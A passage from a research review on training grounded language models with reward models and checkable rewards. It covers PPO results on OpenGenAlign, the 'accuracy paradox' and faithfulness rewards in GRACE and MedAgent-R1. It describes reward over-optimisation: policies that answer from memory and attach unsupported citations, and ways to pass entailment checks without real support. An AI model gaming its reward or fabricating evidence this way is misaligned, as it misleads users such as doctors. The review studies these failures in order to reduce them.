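Best-of-N sampling selects the warm description whenever it appears at least once among the N answers, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98^N. The method can make an answer at most N times as likely as it is in a single sample.

Reinforcement learning has no such ceiling, so developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The penalty is based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new policy's probabilities are from the old ones:

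KL(π, π_ref) = sum over all answers y of π(y) · ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

If β is the weight of the penalty, the policy with the best balance of score and penalty is

π(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

This is the formula for implicit reward models, solved for the policy. A lead of 0.8 multiplies the warm description's odds by e^(0.8/0.1), or about 3,000, which turns odds of 1 to 49 into odds of about 61 to 1. Real training doesn't fully reach this optimum. A heavier penalty also limits the damage, and with β at 0.5, only 9% of the descriptions would give the wrong time.

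Researchers call it over-optimisation when reward scores keep rising while the text gets worse. Pairwise accuracy doesn't measure two things that affect this. The first is the size of the margins, since a large mistake on a few answers can outweigh many small correct preferences. The second is whether the mistakes follow a pattern. Random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of prompts, but a consistent preference for warm descriptions pushes the policy in the same direction every time.

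### Reinforcement learning on *OpenGenAlign*

Zhang and colleagues trained two chat models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They trained each model in two separate runs. One run used their grounded reward model, which chose correctly on 85.9% of the test pairs. The other used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2, the most accurate of the eight general reward models at 78.1%. The prompts came from the same three collections of web questions, restaurant entries and news articles.

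o3 then compared each trained policy's answers with those of its starting model. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement.

| Task | 8B policy, grounded reward model | 8B policy, general reward model | 3B policy, grounded reward model | 3B policy, general reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 85.2 | 66.6 | 72.4 | 62.6 |
| Data-to-text | 89.4 | 74.1 | 91.0 | 85.0 |
| Summarisation | 88.6 | 75.0 | 80.0 | 67.2 |
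| Average | 87.7 | 71.9 | 81.1 | 71.6 |

The general reward model still helped considerably. This evidence suggests that a developer without grounded preference data would do better to train with a good general reward model than not to train at all.

The grounded reward model helped more on every task and at both model sizes. Zhang and colleagues compared each policy only with its starting model, but the Bradley-Terry model gives a rough estimate of how the trained policies would do against each other. The odds of beating the starting 8B model are 87.7 to 12.3 for the policy trained with grounded preferences and 71.9 to 28.1 for the other. Dividing the first odds by the second gives 2.8 to 1, so the first policy would win about 74% of the time. For the 3B policies, the same calculation gives 63%.

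The 8B policy also benefited more on tasks where the grounded reward model had a larger accuracy lead over the general one. The accuracy lead on test pairs was 10.2 points for question answering, 8.2 for data-to-text and 5.2 for summarisation, and the corresponding leads in win rate were 18.6, 15.3 and 13.6 points. The 3B policy, however, benefited most on summarisation, and three tasks are too few to establish a trend.

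The main weakness is that o3 both judged the policies and labelled the pairs used to train the grounded reward model. The reward model could have learned o3's biases and passed them on to the policy, whose outputs o3 would then favour. Some of the 16-point difference for the 8B policy may therefore come from a closer match to those biases. Human comparisons of the two trained policies would show how much.

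Zhang and colleagues also scored the trained policies with their grounded reward model, which provides a partial check for over-optimisation. A policy that had learned to exploit this reward model should win far more often by its scores than by o3's verdicts. The 8B policy trained with it won 90.5% of comparisons by the reward model's scores and 87.7% by o3's verdicts, a gap of 2.8 points. The gap was larger, at 6.4 points, for the 8B policy trained with the general reward model, although that policy was never trained against the grounded one. The corresponding gaps for the 3B policies were 7.3 and 5.7 points. These gaps don't clearly indicate over-optimisation, but they can't reveal a fault that o3 and the reward model share.

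A win rate also reflects overall judgments of quality, so a policy could in principle win more often by writing more complete responses while making no fewer false claims.

### Choosing the best of several answers

Zhang and colleagues also tried their reward model on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two collections of questions that require facts from several documents. Neither was part of its training data. They compared a single answer from the starting policy with the highest-scoring of four answers, and with a single answer from the policy after PPO:

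| Policy and questions | One answer | Best of 4 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, HotpotQA | 28.5 | 39.3 | 37.2 |
| 8B, HotpotQA | 38.3 | 46.4 | 48.1 |
| 3B, MuSiQue | 8.7 | 15.0 | 15.3 |
| 8B, MuSiQue | 14.6 | 24.9 | 26.4 |

The reward model improved the answers to unfamiliar questions by 6 to 12 points. However, the experiment includes no general reward model, so it can't show that the gain came from grounded preferences. A general reward model might have picked the better answers just as well, especially since these questions have short, well-defined answers.

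Jin and colleagues compared seven reward models on 200 questions from each of the same two collections. They had Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-70B write 32 answers to every question, then used each reward model to choose the best one. Reward models that did better on the multi-hop reasoning pairs of RAG-RewardBench also tended to choose better answers, with an average correlation of 0.80.

The correlation of 0.80 is strong, but it rests on seven reward models, so the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.97. It also concerns only one of the benchmark's six categories, although Jin and colleagues describe it in their introduction as a correlation with performance on RAG-RewardBench in general. The multi-hop pairs draw on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, so the benchmark and the practical test use the same kind of questions, which should make the benchmark a good predictor.

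The measure of success raises a further problem. Jin and colleagues scored the chosen answers by recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the response, because language models usually write much more than the short reference. But adding words can never lower recall, so a response that lists three possible birth dates for Mikhail Baryshnikov scores full marks as long as one is right. The test therefore shows that benchmark accuracy predicts whether the right answer appears somewhere in the text. It does not measure whether the rest of the text contains unsupported claims.

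Malik and colleagues report a similar result for RewardBench 2, whose scores correlate strongly with the results of best-of-N sampling. For PPO, they describe the scores as a helpful signal but warn against simply picking the highest-scoring reward model. If the reward model and the policy come from different model lineages, the trained policy can be much worse.

Both reward models compared on *OpenGenAlign* derive from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as does the 8B policy, so a mismatch between reward model and policy can't explain why one reward model did better. But the benefit of a grounded reward model might shrink when it is used with a policy from another family.

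### The accuracy paradox

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) provides the main evidence against relying on accuracy. Its grounded task was to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions using several passages. The researchers trained separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness from Longformer, a model designed for long inputs. They varied the amount of training to produce reward models with accuracy ranging from 64% to 77% for factuality, 49% to 69% for relevance and 44% to 70% for completeness.

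They then used PPO with these reward models to train policies of three sizes from T5, an older family of language models. Training stopped if the KL divergence from the starting policy passed a set limit, which restricts over-optimisation. They scored the resulting policies with three other reward models. On all three qualities, the best policies came from moderately accurate reward models.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the most accurate reward models cause overfitting, while moderately accurate ones give more varied rewards and so encourage the policy to explore. Their measurements only partly support this. The best-performing reward model gave more variable rewards than the most accurate one for relevance and completeness, but less variable rewards for factuality. The KL divergence also varied by task. It was lower with the best-performing reward model for relevance, but higher for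 factuality and completeness.

There is a simpler explanation for at least some of the result. The reward models that judged the policies were hardly better than the best ones used in training, with accuracies of 77.8% for factuality, 70.9% for completeness and 69.6% for relevance. Suppose a training reward model is right on 77% of factuality judgements, the evaluator is right on 77.8%, and their mistakes are independent. The share of judgements on which they agree is then

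0.77 × 0.778 + 0.23 × 0.222 = 0.65

The evaluator would disagree with an equally good reward model more than a third of the time. It could also give the highest scores to a policy whose reward model happened to make the same mistakes as the evaluator. With evaluators of this quality, it is hard to tell whether a policy became less factual or only matches the evaluator's errors less closely.

If ten reward models were equally useful and chance decided which policy scored highest, the most accurate reward model would come first only one time in ten, on average. So a different reward model coming first is weak evidence of a paradox.

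Training a reward model for longer also often makes its scores more extreme, and doubling every score has the same effect on the ideal policy as halving β. A reward model trained for longer could therefore move the policy too far from the reference model even if its rankings were better. Rescaling all the reward models' scores to the same spread before PPO would separate this effect from that of accuracy.

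The finding may still be correct, but these caveats make it risky to apply it beyond small T5 models to reward models trained on different kinds of preference data. Those reward models differ in what they have learned as well as in how long they trained.

### When accuracy is a good guide

Accuracy should best predict the quality of the text when the test answers resemble those the policy will write. The resemblance is fairly close on *OpenGenAlign*, where the training and test prompts come from the same collections. Instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models, from the same families as the policies, also wrote some of the test answers. In Jin and colleagues' test, the benchmark contains the same kinds of question that the policies answer.

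Malik and colleagues found that a reward model's benchmark score is a more reliable guide to results from best-of-N sampling than from PPO. This may be because best-of-N sampling only chooses among answers that the starting policy could already write and raises an answer's probability by at most a factor of N, while PPO can make a rare answer the usual one.

A large difference in accuracy is more informative than a small one. The grounded reward model was almost 8 points more accurate than the general one on *OpenGenAlign* after training on preferences about the task. Near the top of Chen and colleagues' range, the differences are small enough that score scales, noise and the evaluator's mistakes can determine which policy looks best.

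This explanation is plausible, but the experiments differ too much to confirm it. A better test would be to train the same starting policy with each of several reward models that share a base model but differ in grounded accuracy, and have people check the policy's claims at regular intervals. If reward model accuracy predicts how well grounded the policy's text is early in training but predicts it poorly later, over-optimisation is the likely reason.

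### Rewarding correct answers can reduce faithfulness

A developer can avoid learned preferences by rewarding something checkable, most obviously a correct final answer. But the reasoning or evidence given for a correct answer can still be invented.

In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) tested this with questions that a policy answers step by step from supplied documents. In their human-labelled test set, 49.5% of the responses with at least one unfaithful step still reached the right answer, and a reward for the final answer alone gives those responses full credit. The rate may be lower in ordinary use because they chose difficult cases for the test set.

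They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm that Hu and colleagues used for OpenReward. One version received a reward only for the final answer. Another also received a reward from a model trained to check each step against the documents. The table shows results before training, after training with the answer reward alone, and after training with both rewards. F1 measures the overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer.

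| Model | F1 on grounded questions | Faithfulness, Qwen judge | Faithfulness, Gemma judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 17.7 → 39.1 → 40.1 | 67.7 → 63.6 → 74.6 | 68.2 → 64.8 → 74.1 |
| 4B | 49.1 → 53.8 → 55.2 | 77.3 → 77.7 → 78.7 | 74.3 → 75.6 → 76.2 |
| 8B | 53.2 → 60.2 → 63.5 | 78.3 → 76.1 → 79.1 | 78.4 → 77.5 → 79.8 |

Rewarding only the answer more than doubled the 1.7B model's score on the questions but made its reasoning less faithful. Faithfulness also fell slightly in the 8B model, but not in the 4B model. Adding a reward for faithful steps gave every model better answers and more faithful reasoning than before training.

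The gain is large only for the smallest model. Faithfulness rose by 0.8 to 1.9 points for the 4B and 8B models. The judges also aren't fully independent of the reward. Qwen3.5-27B, one of the two judges, helped label the data that trained the step-checking model, as did another model from the Gemma family. These figures also cover only the reasoning steps, which users of a finished system may never read.

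Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, measured the text that users read. Their policy, built on Qwen2.5-7B, searches medical guidelines, research abstracts and a database of medical facts, then writes a summary of the evidence with citations, followed by an answer. They give the example of a drug recommendation that is correct but cites a 38% reduction in heart problems when the trial found 14%. A doctor who trusted that figure might monitor the patient less closely.

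| Training | Correct answers | Fabricated claims | Evidence completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 69.6 | 16.5 | 65.1 |
| Then rewards for correct answers only | 74.6 | 31.8 | 58.7 |
| Then rewards for correct and supported answers | 75.1 | 4.7 | 82.6 |

Rewarding only correct answers nearly doubled the rate of fabricated claims, meaning claims that have no citation or that the cited passage doesn't support. Chen, Zhang and Cai conclude that the policy learned to answer from memory and then add citations that looked suitable. A test in which they replaced the retrieved documents with irrelevant text supports this conclusion. The policy trained only on correctness lost 5 points of accuracy, while the policy trained on support lost 17.

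The evaluation is more independent than those of *OpenGenAlign* and *GRACE*. GPT-5.5 judged the claims, and a different, much smaller model supplied the reward during training. Physicians who checked GPT-5.5's judgements largely agreed with them.

An overall score would have hidden the drop in factual support. GPT-5.5 also rated the responses on five qualities, each out of 5. After training on correctness alone, the average rose from 3.42 to 3.65 because the responses had become more accurate, relevant and consistent, but the rating for factual support fell from 3.25 to 2.82. The overall verdicts that o3 gave on *OpenGenAlign* could hide a similar drop, so a separate count of unsupported claims there would be valuable.

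### How to reward support

The reward in *MedAgent-R1* uses an entailment model, which estimates the probability that one text implies another. For every claim in the evidence summary, it checks the passages that the claim cites. The total reward is

reward = correct × gate + λ₂ · relevance of the searches + λ₃ · support − λ₄ · number of searches

where *correct* is 1 or 0, the λs are fixed weights, and the number of searches is a share of the maximum allowed. If every claim passes a minimum probability, the gate is 1 and *support* is the average probability over the claims. If any claim fails, the gate is 0 and *support* becomes a fixed penalty.

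An answer might contain four claims with probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.10. A reward based on their average, 0.74, would let three good claims make up for an invented one. If each claim must instead reach a minimum of, say, 0.5, the fourth claim fails and the policy gets no credit for its correct answer.

Removing the gate but keeping the support term raised the share of fabricated claims from 4.7% to 12.8%. Removing both raised it to 28.5%. Accuracy stayed close to 75% in all three cases, so the full reward made the policy more faithful with almost no loss of accuracy.

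The other terms guard against new ways to earn reward without better evidence. A policy that ran many searches and cited a dozen passages per claim would have a good chance of citing one that happened to match. The penalty for each search discourages this, although removing it raised fabrication only to 5.8%.

Direct rewards can also be over-optimised. Chen, Zhang and Cai acknowledge that an entailment model may miss misleading emphasis or an omitted caveat. A policy optimised hard enough against this reward could learn to write claims that pass the check and still mislead.

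### Rewarding abstention

General reward models do worst on abstention, so a direct reward for it would be especially useful. A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else discourages abstention, because even a wild guess earns more on average than saying that the documents don't help.

*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets rewards based on the policy's performance before training. If the policy initially answered a share x of questions correctly and a share y incorrectly, a correct response gets a reward of y, a needless abstention gets 0, and a wrong answer gets −x. An abstention counts as correct if the documents don't contain the answer.

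If the documents do contain the answer and the policy has a probability p of getting it right, an attempt is worth

p · y − (1 − p) · x

which is positive only if p is greater than x / (x + y). For a policy that started with 60% correct and 30% wrong answers, the threshold is 0.60 / 0.90, or two thirds. A weaker policy with 30% correct and 60% wrong has a threshold of only one third, so its rewards put more weight on finding correct answers.

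The method also checks each reasoning step against the evidence needed for the question. It rewards unsupported steps less when a response succeeds and penalizes supported steps less when a response fails. On three sets of multi-document questions, Gui and colleagues report that the rate of wrong answers was 4.7 points lower and the rate of correct answers 1.6 points higher than with earlier methods that rewarded checkable outcomes.

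In *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025) used a more direct scheme. They first trained models on answerable questions, with rewards for correct statements and for citations that an entailment model accepted. They then added unanswerable questions and rewarded responses that closely matched a standard refusal.

This raised the average groundedness score, which combines correct answers, citations and refusals, by 11.5 points for models that reason before they answer and by 7.0 points for ordinary chat models. But Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went from answering at most 4% of the questions to answering all of them, including those it should have refused.

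GRPO's way of comparing attempts probably explains this failure. If the first stage teaches a model always to answer, all eight attempts at an unanswerable question will be unsupported answers. None will earn the refusal reward, so the model will have no better attempt to learn from. Training on a few good refusals before the second stage might prevent this.

Sim and colleagues also compared direct rewards with training on existing grounded examples, either good responses alone or preference pairs. Training on examples worked well for questions whose answers are lists, while direct rewards did better on long explanations. Applying direct rewards after training on examples improved long answers further.

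### Summaries and other long texts

Zhang and colleagues argue that checkable rewards can't replace reward models for long texts, because there is no single right answer to compare them with. This is true of correctness, but an entailment check needs only the source and the text, so it could apply to a news summary or a restaurant description as well as to a medical answer. Chen, Zhang and Cai note that researchers already widely use entailment models to detect inconsistent summaries. However, all four studies of direct rewards trained their policies on questions with known answers and partly based the reward on matching those answers.

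An entailment reward would be easy to exploit in summarization. A policy that copied the first sentence of every article would receive a nearly perfect score for support, since a text entails its own sentences. In *MedAgent-R1*, the reward for correct answers stops the policy from writing something safe but useless. A summary has no correct answer to reward, so the developer needs another way to measure whether it covers the important points.

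A general reward model could supply that measure. On ContextualJudgeBench, general reward models judged the completeness of summaries better than those trained on grounded question pairs, but judged faithfulness less well. A developer could therefore use the general reward model's score only if every claim in the summary passes the entailment check. This would reward the policy for including more of the article, but not for adding unsupported claims. None of the four studies tested this combination, and it would still depend on how well the entailment model handles the long sources and subtle errors that make summaries difficult to judge.
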